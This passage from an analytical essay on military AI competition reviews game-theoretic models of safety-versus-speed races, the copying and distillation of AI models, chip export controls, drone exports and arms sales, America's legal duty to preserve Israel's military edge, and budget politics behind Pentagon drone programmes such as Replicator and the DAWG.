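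They apply this to autonomous weapons, which they say major powers had avoided fielding for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial improvement might persuade a government that such weapons were safe enough while serious risks remained. That was a reasonable concern in 2022, but it applies less to Russia now. Russia's Molniya drones have picked their own targets over Zaporizhzhia, so its army has already abandoned the restraint that better software might have weakened.

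### The laggard with a chance

In Stafford and colleagues' model, a close race can be safer than one in which a state is somewhat behind, though many people would expect it to be the most dangerous kind. The lagging state understands the technology only crudely, so anything it fields is risky. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

Whether the laggard gambles depends on how much it would hate to lose and how well its cruder technology works. Let p be the chance that the cruder version ends the contest in one round, in victory or disaster. Under certain conditions, the result depends on e × p. If this product is no more than twice the disaster risk of the cautious version, nobody fields anything until someone has mastered the technology. If the product is somewhat larger, the laggard waits until it catches up, so a close race is riskier. If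 it is larger still, the laggard gambles at once, and the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up.

The most reckless state is therefore a bitter rival that is behind but still has a real chance of winning. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, and one that could live with losing waits. Stafford and colleagues think that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a weapon, but that Russia might. The leader may then take more risk too, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. Their result supports Scharre's concern that China's military may take more risks because it feels behind, but only if it also thinks it can win.

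The same patterns appear when an accident mainly hurts the state that caused it. During the Second World War, as the US military changed quickly from biplanes to jets, aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. Such accidents matter for AI weapons because a faulty drone is more likely to kill its own army's troops or nearby civilians than to cause a disaster for both rivals.

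Some experimental evidence about laggards comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Every unsafe choice raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

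Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either, but the state of the race did. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those behind chose it more often than those ahead.

The finding about falling behind is less secure than the one about copying an opponent. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both only after their original predictions had failed, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The players were also individuals in a game, without the commanders, budgets or test ranges that states have. Still, the result casts doubt on the hope that making the dangers of AI weapons clearer will be enough to make states careful.

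### How much a small lead decides

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the best score always wins. Real research involves luck, and a better weapon does not always win a war. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for this with a number m, which they call decisiveness. It sets how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning:

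chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

As before, performance is ability minus precautions, so a state can gain a lead of 0.1 by giving up a tenth of the maximum precautions. That lead raises an even chance of winning to about 52 percent when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 10, and 99 percent when m is 50. A state's incentive to skip tests is therefore weak when m is 1 and strong when m is 50.

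Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that danger grows when the loser fields its technology too, because a state's own care then protects it from only part of the risk. With weapons, the loser normally does field its technology. Russia and Ukraine both fly AI drones, and neither stops when the other has a better one.

Decisiveness also explains much of Armstrong and colleagues' result about information. When states can see each other's abilities, those that are far apart compete less, and those that are close cut more corners. The first effect is usually stronger, so openness makes the race safer than when each state knows only its own ability. The reverse is true in highly decisive races, where luck matters less and, at the extreme, the smallest lead always wins. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, the switch comes at m = 6, where a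 lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. A race in which no state knows even its own ability is the safest, or at least never more dangerous than one in which each state knows only its own, but no government could arrange that.

Their historical examples are suggestive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was possible. The United States then spent heavily on the project and tested the bomb even though some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race becoming more decisive and its competitors therefore taking less care. But the United States had entered the war in the meantime, which would have made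 it hurry anyway.

They blame secrecy for the American missile buildup, which was a response to a Soviet lead that didn't exist. Soviet leaders had exaggerated their arsenal, perhaps hoping that the Americans would give up, and the Americans couldn't check their claims. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles. This shows that secrecy can speed up an arms race, but it is weaker evidence about safety, since building more missiles doesn't necessarily mean testing them less.

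A qualitative advantage can be decisive without being dangerous, because the danger also depends on how much a state would lose by falling behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that states developing the next fighter jet or tank are unlikely to cut many corners, even against a bitter rival, because losing that race would hurt them only a little. The stakes may also be low for software that helps a drone hit moving vehicles, at least in peacetime, when a rival has time to copy it or find a way to jam the drone. They would be higher for AI that could find all of a rival's nuclear missiles, since the state without it might lose its main protection.

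Leaders' beliefs about these things may matter more than the truth. When Trump promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage," he describes the kind of race in which the models predict that competitors will take the least care over safety. If he is wrong about how much a lead in AI is worth, the United States could give up safety and get very little for it.

### Reasons to slow down

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 model of the race to AGI, gives a reason to doubt that a large enough danger would make rivals careful. If a catastrophe would harm both rivals equally whoever caused it, its size doesn't affect whether each prefers to go first or let the other go first. This argument is persuasive when a rival is certain to deploy anyway, but less so when one state's restraint might lead the other to wait.

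*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a model of a frontrunner and a laggard to reach a more hopeful conclusion, that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. In this model too, the gain from racing depends on how uncertain the outcome is. If two evenly matched countries both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If one instead races with 85 percent of full safety, its chance rises to 54 percent when uncertainty is high (σ = 1 in the model) and to 82 percent when it is low (σ = 0.1).

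In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking AI firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, where 1 is the fastest a firm can improve its AI. The firms risk disaster only while the better AI is ahead of safety knowledge. Each firm can race at full speed or pace itself, improving its AI no faster than safety allows.

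Suppose that each firm's profits would grow at a yearly rate v if both raced, and that the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever they are ahead of safety. Starting level with safety, both do better by pacing forever than by racing forever if that risk is greater than

(1 − g) × v

If profits would grow by 10 percent a year and safety advances at half its full speed, pacing is better for both firms once the yearly risk passes 5 percent. But each may still be tempted to race alone. Fudenberg and Koh found that racing is the only stable pattern when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In between, both patterns are stable, so whether equally cautious firms race or pace can depend on what they expect each other to do.

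Faster progress on safety makes pacing more likely in Fudenberg and Koh's model but leads to risk compensation in Stafford and colleagues'. These results are compatible because the models are about different kinds of progress. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a dangerous version becomes somewhat less dangerous, so states are more willing to use it. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can improve their AI faster without any risk, so they give up less by holding back.

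Pacing is harder when firms can hide their capabilities. If a new capability becomes visible only after a delay, a firm can build a lead before its rival responds, and a longer delay makes cheating more attractive. This is a problem for military AI, which is easy to hide.

A leader could also share its older discoveries with a laggard that agrees to give up the most dangerous research. Stafford and Trager (2022) examine such a pact in *The IAEA Solution*. Each time the leader learns something new, it passes on one earlier result, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, they go back to racing.

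The pact is more durable than a cash payment. A laggard that takes money and stops research falls further behind until it is no longer a threat, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

When the stakes are high, a pact may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the laggard must be exactly two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it prefers to race because it might win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader isn't worried enough to share. Stafford and Trager also found that a pact can sometimes survive even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. For that to happen, research must be costly or risky enough, or the final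 prize far enough away, that cheating isn't worth it.

Their model for the pact is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet drafts dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons. The superpowers added the promises about civilian technology after other countries, some of them nearly able to build a bomb, objected to getting nothing in return.

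The comparison with AI is imperfect because turning civilian nuclear technology into a weapon takes years of visible work, while AI that a leader shared for civilian use might guide a drone within weeks. Some studies have found that even under the nuclear bargain, countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek the bomb.

### When testing also makes a weapon better

Most of these models share assumptions that fit military AI poorly. They treat each state as a single decision-maker, so they leave out officials who skip tests to meet a deadline. Many also assume that the race has a finish line and that the danger is a single great disaster. Competition in military AI has no obvious end, and most of its failures will be small enough to learn from, though an army may not bother to learn from failures that kill only outsiders.

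The most important assumption is that safety and performance conflict. Armstrong and colleagues, and later Emery-Xu and colleagues, simply model performance as ability minus precautions. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that a weapon designed for the greatest advantage may sometimes also be the safest in certain respects. They claim only that the tradeoff is common enough to be worth studying.

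If an unreliable weapon also performs badly, the results can change completely. Take Armstrong and colleagues' race with five teams that know nobody's ability, in which the risk of disaster is 60 percent. Now suppose that testing finds faults that would have slowed a team down, and so wins back a share b of what it costs. The score becomes c − (1 − b) × s, and the level of precautions becomes

s = μ / (e × n × (1 − b))

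up to a maximum of 1. If testing wins back half its cost, precautions double and the risk falls to 20 percent. If it wins back 60 percent, every team takes full precautions and the risk disappears, although the rivalry is as bitter as before. Testing doesn't have to pay for itself entirely to survive a race.

Armed forces want reliable weapons, so competition could plausibly lead them to fix faults rather than cut corners, but this depends on the fault. If a drone loses its target whenever there is smoke, its army will lose battles, which gives the army a reason to find the problem and fix it. If the drone sometimes mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, the people in the ambulance die, but the army loses only one drone. Finding that fault takes just as much testing and benefits the army much less, so competition gives it less reason to do the testing.

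An army can't easily test for faults that appear only when two sides' weapons interact, and a commander who worries about them will field the weapon later than one who doesn't. A state in an intense race may therefore test thoroughly whether its weapons hit their targets, but do much less to test whether they choose the right ones.

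## How AI weapons spread, and what arms sales add

A state with a secure lead can take its time testing its weapons, but a state whose rivals will soon have the same weapons may feel it has to rush. Huntington thought rivals always catch up, and many scholars of international relations agree. They cite an "advantage of backwardness," by which a state that is behind can skip the expensive research and copy the result. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) argues that copying was much easier a century ago than it is now.

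### Why stolen blueprints are not enough

Gilli and Gilli compared two rising powers. Imperial Germany tried to match British battleships between 1890 and 1915, and China more recently tried to match American stealth fighters with its J-20. China had the harder task because weapons had become so much more complex, even though it had huge foreign investment, far more trade and information stolen through cyber espionage.

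Gilli and Gilli told Gady (2019) in an interview that a modern weapon has hundreds of thousands of components, and that a tiny mistake in one of them can be catastrophic. For example, the cooling holes in an engine may be slightly too wide, or a worker may rinse a new weld in water with too much chloroform in it. A stolen design may be out of date, and it may not explain how to make a material or fit the parts together. Much of what engineers know is tacit, meaning they learned it by doing the work and can't fully write it down. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote the former defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

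China had been working on jet engines for fighters since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in the decade before the interview, but its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. China has since put its own engines in the J-20, which is consistent with Gilli and Gilli's argument that copying has become slow, not impossible.

They were less successful with drones. In the same interview, Mauro Gilli said the predictions of widespread drone warfare made between 2012 and 2016 now looked "surreal." He argued that reliable drones were hard to build, basic countermeasures could defeat them, and most countries lacked the communications networks to fly them. The war in Ukraine has since shown that two armies can fly drones in huge numbers. His reasons apply best to large aircraft that depend on satellites and distant bases. A small drone made from commercial parts needs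 much less support, and one that guides itself over the last part of its flight can keep going when the enemy jams its radio link. AI therefore removes some of the obstacles he thought would stop drones from spreading.

### Copying a model

The AI models that help militaries sort intelligence and plan operations are easier to copy than a jet engine. Through distillation, a rival can train its own model on the original's answers without breaking into anything. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) thinks this is a main reason American models have lost much of their lead. On the Arena leaderboard for AI models, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in the 2026 edition of Stanford's *AI Index*. But better research at Chinese companies would also have narrowed the gap, and Elbaum's figures don't show how much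 each cause contributed.

His example of cheap distillation is a 2023 Stanford project that spent $600 to produce a model that followed instructions about as well as one he says cost $82,000 to train. The saving was smaller than this suggests, because the $600 paid only for training an existing model, Llama, further on answers from an OpenAI model. Meta had already released Llama's weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned, to researchers. Distillation is cheapest when it starts from a good model, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide one.

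Since 2022 the United States has tried to protect its lead by restricting exports of advanced chips. These controls can make it more expensive for China to train the largest models, though distillation reduces the computing that a follower needs. The controls do little to restrict the chips used inside drones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues examined the published requirements of the V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in autonomous swarms. Its software needs a chip that performs about 100 trillion operations per second. The 2023 export limit started at 4,800 trillion, 48 times as much.

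The V-Bat's requirements match a version of the Jetson Orin, the kind of computer that Ukrainian specialists found in the Molniya. A limit low enough to block the Jetson would also block chips for many civilian robots. Samsung makes the Jetson with a process from 2018, and China's largest chipmaker advertises a more advanced process. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore expect China to produce an equivalent soon.

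### What does not copy easily

Even a perfect copy of a model is not yet a weapon. Elbaum acknowledges that the Pentagon also has to connect its models to other systems, test them and get them to the troops. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think engineers who can do this work are easy enough to find. They expect military data to be the main limit, because a program learns to recognize camouflaged tanks from pictures of them, and few civilian companies have many such pictures. They therefore advise governments to guard military data and trained weapons models instead of restricting AI research in general.

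Ukraine has more of this data than almost anyone. OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, had collected two million hours by the end of 2024, according to its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev. An ally that gets such footage can skip years of collecting its own. But footage of Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields may not prepare a drone for a war in the Taiwan Strait, so the ally would have to retest software trained on it.

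Experience of using a weapon spreads mostly through people. Kempkey and colleagues report that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. They also report that drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to the cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones, although the attacks had started rising before those reports appeared. Kempkey and colleagues think human skill has spread this way so far, but not knowledge of AI.

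Attempts to stop people from sharing knowledge can backfire. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recall the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who then became the father of China's rocket program. They think visa bans on Chinese AI researchers could have the same result.

Copying also affects safety. A state that distills a model gets much of its ability but none of the records of where the model failed in testing. It has to repeat the tests or do without them, and a state hurrying to catch up may skip them. A leading state that expects to be copied has reasons to hurry too. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to have early access to new models, which would lengthen the American lead, but soldiers would be using each model before millions of ordinary users had found its faults. He also wants automated safety limits on the models the Pentagon adapts, though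 these can catch only faults that someone has thought of.

### What a sale sets off

A state that can't copy a weapon can often buy it. Sellers have a financial reason to agree, because exports spread the cost of development over more units. If a weapon costs $10 billion to develop and the seller's own forces buy 100, development adds $100 million to the cost of each one. Selling another 100 abroad cuts that to $50 million. The effect is larger for AI, because nearly all the cost of software is in developing it.

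An arms sale also gives the seller influence over the buyer, who depends on the seller for spare parts, training and upgrades, sometimes for decades. Kasapoglu, of the Hudson Institute in Washington, supports selling American F-35 stealth fighters to Saudi Arabia partly to keep the kingdom from moving closer to China's military.

The buyer's rivals then want something to counter the new weapon. The seller may also need to respond, because enemies have more chances to study a weapon once it is abroad. According to Ynetnews' *US approves potential $24.3 billion sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia* (2026), the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency examined whether China could learn about the F-35's radar through its presence in Saudi Arabia, which uses Chinese telecommunications equipment. If China learned how the radar works, the United States would have to improve its own aircraft to regain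 its advantage.

U.S. arms sales could create demand for the next generation of weapons even if the United States were on good terms with every country it arms.

### How American law protects Israel's edge

Israel is the clearest case, because American law requires the United States to keep it militarily ahead of other countries in the region. The idea of a qualitative edge comes from the Cold War, when the Warsaw Pact had more troops in Europe and American planners wanted better weapons to compensate. The United States later applied the idea to Israel, which is much smaller than its potential enemies. The Congressional Research Service's *Israel’s Qualitative Military Edge and Possible U.S. Arms Sales* (2020) explains how this informal practice became a legal duty in 2008.

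The 2008 law defines the edge as "the ability to counter and defeat any credible conventional military threat" from a state, a possible coalition or a non-state group. Israel must be able to do this with "minimal damage and casualties," using technically superior weapons in sufficient quantity. The definition also covers command systems, intelligence and surveillance, where militaries now use a lot of AI.

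The president must assess Israel's military edge every four years. Before exporting any weapon to another country in the Middle East, the U.S. government must also determine that the sale would not harm that edge. Pentagon and State Department officials consult Israel and compare what the buyer would get with what Israel has. They may classify the result. The government then sends Congress a notice that includes a standard statement that the sale will not alter the basic military balance in the region.

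A 2014 law added that when the administration gives notice of a major arms sale to one of Israel's neighbors, it must also explain how Israel could respond and identify any new capability or training Israel may need. The Congressional Research Service's examples show that the United States was already compensating Israel for such sales before the law.

| Year | What the United States agreed to sell | What it offered Israel |
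|---|---|---|
| 1992 | F-15 fighters to Saudi Arabia | Apache and Blackhawk helicopters, and American equipment stored in Israel |
| 2007 | Guided bombs to Saudi Arabia | More advanced guided bombs |
| 2010 | A package including F-15s to Saudi Arabia | 20 more F-35s |
| 2013 | Advanced F-16s to the United Arab Emirates | Refueling aircraft, radar, missiles that attack radars, and V-22 Ospreys |

Israel later canceled the V-22 purchase because it couldn't afford the aircraft, so compensation has a limit. In each case, though, the United States offered better weapons to both sides.

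A hypothetical example shows how this affects the rest of the region. Suppose Israel's air force rates 120 on some scale, a neighbor's rates 100, and the United States wants Israel to stay 20 percent ahead. If a sale lifts the neighbor to 130, Israel must rise to 156 to keep its 20 percent lead. A third country rated 110 was stronger than the neighbor but is now well behind it, and it gets no compensation. If that country is Iran, it has a reason to build more missiles or buy drones elsewhere.

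The law can also slow the spread of weapons. Israel normally gets American equipment first. It received the F-15 six years before Saudi Arabia and the F-16 three years before Egypt. The United States has also delayed or withheld parts, such as extra fuel tanks and bomb racks for Saudi F-15s. The edge applies to Israel's forces as a whole, so a neighbor may have a better version of one weapon. The United Arab Emirates, for example, flies more advanced F-16s than Israel does.

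### The Saudi F-35 sale

On September 17, 2026, the State Department approved the possible sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia. Al-Monitor's *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls this a significant change in policy, since Israel had been the only country in the Middle East with the aircraft. The Saudi fleet would be nearly as large as Israel's, which has 50 F-35s according to i24NEWS's *US moves ahead with $24.3 billion F-35 sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026). Congress could still block the sale, and Morganbesser (2026), in *Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale*, expected opposition there.

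The State Department announced that the sale "will not alter the military balance in the region." This is almost exactly the standard wording, so it reveals little about how officials reached their conclusion. Ten months earlier, Axios' *U.S. will sell Saudi Arabia advanced F-35 fighter jets, Trump says* (2025) had said that the jets would change the balance and affect Israel's edge.

Both could be partly right, because two F-35s that look the same may not be equally capable. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that the United States could keep the Saudi jets inferior through their software. Israel has its own version of the aircraft, with Israeli electronics and weapons, and years of experience flying it in combat. So a seller could export the airframe and preserve a qualitative advantage by limiting the software. This might be an easy way to keep a lead, but it also makes the lead harder for others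 to see. An Iranian planner looking at 48 Saudi F-35s would not know which capabilities the United States had left out and might prepare for fully capable jets.

Israel wants more than a software advantage. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel seeks 'compensation' from US for Saudi F-35 deal* reported the day after the approval that Israel was expected to ask for weapons the United States had so far refused to sell it, including autonomous strike systems, drone swarms and bombs for destroying deep bunkers. If Israel gets the autonomous weapons, the sale of a crewed fighter to Saudi Arabia will have led the United States to sell them.

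That has not happened, and Israel was already struggling to pay for more fighter squadrons. According to The Jerusalem Post, the first Saudi jets would arrive about five years after a deal, while Israel could receive its compensation sooner, so the response to a weapon could reach the region before the weapon does. Five years should be long enough to test an autonomous system properly, if the two governments chose to wait for the results.

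The law was written for weapons that the United States controls, so it doesn't cover a drone that Saudi Arabia buys from China or Turkey, or a civilian computer that ends up guiding one. The Congressional Research Service asked in 2020 how well the policy could work when Russia and China also sell arms in the region. As military quality depends more on software and cheap drones, American officials can assess less of it before a sale.

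### Who sells armed drones

Israel was the first major exporter of a weapon that chooses its own targets. Its Harpy is a loitering munition that hunts enemy radars. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe it as the main weapon of its type in service until about 2015. By 2023 there were at least 24 models from 16 countries, and some could attack vehicles or follow individual people.

Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that Israel sold the Harpy, a loitering munition, to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey, and that China reportedly built its own version. Such weapons are simple enough to copy, unlike stealth fighters. In 2005 the United States suspended some cooperation with Israel on the F-35 because Israel was servicing China's Harpies, and Israel agreed to tighten its controls on arms exports.

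China began exporting larger armed drones around 2011. In 2022, Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann studied which countries had sought and acquired such drones since 1994. Whether a country was a democracy made little difference before 2011, but afterward non-democracies were more likely to seek and get them. They attribute the change largely to Chinese supply, which is reasonable because the United States had been refusing many of the same buyers. But drones were also becoming more useful, and several of the buyers were at war, so demand would have grown somewhat even without China.

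A purchase did not always give the buyer a working force. In 2019 an American inspector general reported that Iraq had more than ten Chinese CH-4 drones, but only one was fully ready for missions. Maintenance was the problem, as Gilli and Gilli would have expected.

Turkey has since overtaken China in armed drone sales. In a 2024 study, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributed about 65 percent of sales since 2018 to Turkey, 26 percent to China and 8 percent to the United States. Azerbaijan and Ukraine both bought the Bayraktar TB2, a fairly cheap Turkish drone. In 2023 Saudi Arabia agreed to buy the larger Akinci, and its maker, Baykar, called the deal the biggest defense export contract in Turkey's history.

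The United States sold few armed drones partly because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement that began in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its members agreed to refuse nearly all exports of missiles and drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. Large drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper fall under this rule. China and Israel are not members, and the TB2 carries too little to be affected.

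American officials have loosened their interpretation of the rule twice. In July 2020, the first Trump administration decided to treat drones slower than 800 kilometers an hour as part of a less restricted category. That September, the United Arab Emirates reportedly asked for Reapers along with its F-35s, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September 2025, the second Trump administration went further and said it would judge requests for large drones the same way as requests for crewed aircraft. The regime cannot force members to interpret its rules strictly.

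These limits depend on how far a drone can fly and how much it can carry, not on its autonomy. The regime therefore restricts a Reaper flown by a human crew on the ground more tightly than a small drone that picks its own targets.

Ukraine is becoming a seller too. Zelenskyy announced in September 2025 that the country would start controlled exports of its weapons, after years of keeping nearly everything for the war. Its drones have a combat record that few competitors can match. That record could improve safety if buyers learned which designs had failed and why, but it could also lead buyers to think they don't need to run their own tests.

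### Do sellers compete by asking for less?

If several countries offer similar drones, a buyer can buy from the one that sets the fewest conditions. The United Arab Emirates did something like this with fighters. In December 2021, it ordered 80 Rafales from France and later that month suspended talks on the American F-35, citing costs and American restrictions on how it could operate the aircraft. American officials who want to relax export rules often argue that refusing a buyer only sends it to China, as Kasapoglu fears with Saudi Arabia. If every seller reasons this way, conditions will get weaker even though no seller wants this.

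Canada's experience with Turkey shows that a buyer can replace a supplier that enforces its terms. Canadian cameras helped the TB2 drone find and track targets. In April 2021 Canada canceled the export permits after concluding that Azerbaijan had used the cameras in its war with Armenia, contrary to Turkey's assurances. Baykar switched to a Turkish camera and kept selling the drone. Enforcing the condition kept Canadian parts out of later wars, but it probably did little to protect people from drone attacks.

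Other buyers have accepted strict conditions to get a weapon they badly wanted. According to the Congressional Research Service, Pakistan got advanced F-16s by agreeing to host American personnel and contractors who check that it doesn't modify the aircraft or share the technology. Buyers of the standard F-35 depend on an American-run computer network for maintenance and spare parts, and would soon have trouble flying without it. Even Israel, which has more freedom than any other foreign buyer, can't change the jet's software code itself.

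Supplier pressure can also change a country's laws. In February 2007 the United States threatened to restrict some technology exports to the United Arab Emirates because companies there were passing goods on to Iran. That September the Emirates passed a law and used it to shut down 40 firms. The problem didn't end, and later U.S. administrations penalized more firms based there, but the threat led to enforcement that the Emirates had not carried out before.

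These conditions mostly protect the seller's secrets or Israel, not civilians. The monitors in Pakistan are there to stop tampering and leaks, but they show that a seller can enforce rules inside another country's armed forces for years. The same methods could enforce a safety constraint. A seller could deliver a drone whose software requires a person to approve each target, keep the code locked, and refuse updates to a buyer that removes the requirement. Altmann and Sauer worry that autonomy might be only a checkbox away, but that would matter less if the buyer could not change the setting.

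This should work best for complex weapons, which buyers can neither copy nor maintain alone, and worst for cheap drones built from civilian parts, which buyers can fit with their own open-weight model. Some drones fall between the two because their makers must keep changing the software to get past new kinds of jamming. Buyers of these drones need the maker's help every few months, so the maker has real power to insist on human approval, provided it is willing to lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

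## How budgets and domestic politics set the pace

A weapon can reach the troops before it is ready even when no rival has anything like it, because the people building it face deadlines at home. Congress votes on funding each year, and a program that has made little progress may lose its money. Companies want sales, and legislators want factories in their states. Huntington noted that a country may expand its forces to help an industry or reduce unemployment, but he did not count this as an arms race because no rival caused it.

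The same politics can also hold a weapon back. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested funding that its comptroller, Jules Hurst, called the largest investment in drone warfare and counter-drone technology in American history (DefenseScoop, 2026). By November, congressional committees had agreed to only a small part of the request.

### Two aircraft that outran their tests

Managers of the V-22 Osprey program skipped most of the planned tests of vortex ring state, even though no rival was about to field a similar tiltrotor. Vortex ring state, the hazard behind the Osprey's fatal crash in April 2000, occurs when the aircraft descends so fast that a rotor sinks into the air it has just pushed down. The rotor then loses lift, and if this happens on only one side, the aircraft rolls over.

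The program manager put a funding deadline ahead of testing. Missing the deadline would have hurt the program immediately, while skipping tests would hurt it only if an aircraft crashed. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* points out that four crashes killed 30 service members during development, and the Pentagon still continued the program. That may have been the right decision, since the military badly wanted an aircraft that could land like a helicopter and cruise like an airplane. But it means a program can survive even after skipped tests and fatal crashes.

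These deadlines come from how Congress grants money. Research funds normally expire if the Pentagon has not committed them within two years. A manager who holds some back for more tests may lose them, and legislators may conclude that the program did not need the full amount.

The F-35 also got ahead of its tests by going into production before its first test flight. Suppose tests then find a faulty part that costs $5 million per aircraft to replace. A military that has bought nothing yet only has to change the design, but one that has already bought 100 aircraft must also pay $500 million for repairs.

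Buying early helps a program politically, because few legislators will vote to cancel an aircraft once workers in many districts depend on it. In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report, Toh and Ayoub (2026) write that traditional contractors have won lasting support by spreading their factories across congressional districts.

Software makes it look cheaper to buy drones first and test them later, because a company can quickly send a correction to the whole fleet. But someone has to notice the fault first. A mechanic will find a cracked part, but if a drone picks the wrong truck and is destroyed in its own attack, nobody may ever learn of the mistake.

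### From Replicator to the DAWG

In August 2023 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of uncrewed aircraft, boats and other machines within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon called the machines "attritable," meaning cheap enough that a commander could accept losing them.

By the August 2025 deadline, the military had fielded only hundreds of autonomous systems, according to a former defense official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Replicator never had much money. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million to it from other programs in 2023, got $200 million in 2024 and asked for $500 million for 2025. Some observers feared that even these sums would take money from munitions and long-range anti-ship missiles for the Pacific. Defense One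 (2026) attributes the program's troubles to criticism from Congress over its slow progress and to its lack of steady funding or a permanent home.

The military analyst Bill Greenwalt warned Congress in October 2023 that the Pentagon could meet such a timetable only in very limited cases, and only outside its normal budgeting rules. Officials missed the date by a wide margin. This is mildly reassuring, because they did not simply field thousands of whatever they had, but there is no evidence that caution caused the delay.

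In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator and moved its drone work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under Special Operations Command. Replicator's work on defenses against small drones went to a separate task force. The DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). That is more than 50 times what officials had sought for Replicator over three years.

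The DAWG's director, Steven Marks, defended its work to the Senate by pointing to Rubicon, a rival Russian unit with its own funding, purchasing and training (Marks, 2026, *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*). Rubicon hunts artillery and supply hubs behind the Ukrainian front. Marks thought it showed that the advantage comes from having autonomous weapons and also from organizing people around them.

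The size of the DAWG request, a 240-fold increase in one year, makes more sense as a response to the congressional calendar than to Rubicon. Rubicon is a good reason to want an organization like the DAWG, but no rival's drone force grew that fast. All but $1 billion of the request depended on reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority, when most bills need 60 of its 100 votes. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline* (2026) explained that this would stop Democrats from holding military increases "hostage" to more spending elsewhere. Republicans could lose a chamber of Congress in the November 2026 elections, so they might not get another chance for years.

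Hurst gave reporters other reasons, saying that reconciliation money suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology because the Pentagon would have more freedom over when to commit it. Both explanations can be true. The rivalry with China and Russia made the Pentagon want drones, and domestic politics was part of the reason it asked for so many at once.

### What the spending figures count

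Published figures for military AI spending show rapid growth, which people often cite as evidence of a race, but the figures measure different things.

| Fiscal year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $5 billion | An outside estimate of Pentagon research and development related to AI |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | The Pentagon's request for autonomous and remotely operated systems |
| 2027 | $74.2 billion | The request for drones, other autonomous systems and defenses against drones |
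| 2027 | $58.5 billion | The request for AI and for networks that link commanders across the services |

The first and third rows measure different things, so the fifteenfold rise between them over seven years does not show how much spending grew. The 2020 figure covers AI research for any purpose, while the later drone figures include airframes, engines and boats. A remotely piloted aircraft with no AI in it would count toward the $13.4 billion. According to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*, 2026 was the first year the Pentagon listed autonomy as its own category, and $9.4 billion of the request was for aircraft. Toh and Ayoub add that the total leaves out AI for other weapons, surveillance, maintenance and office work.

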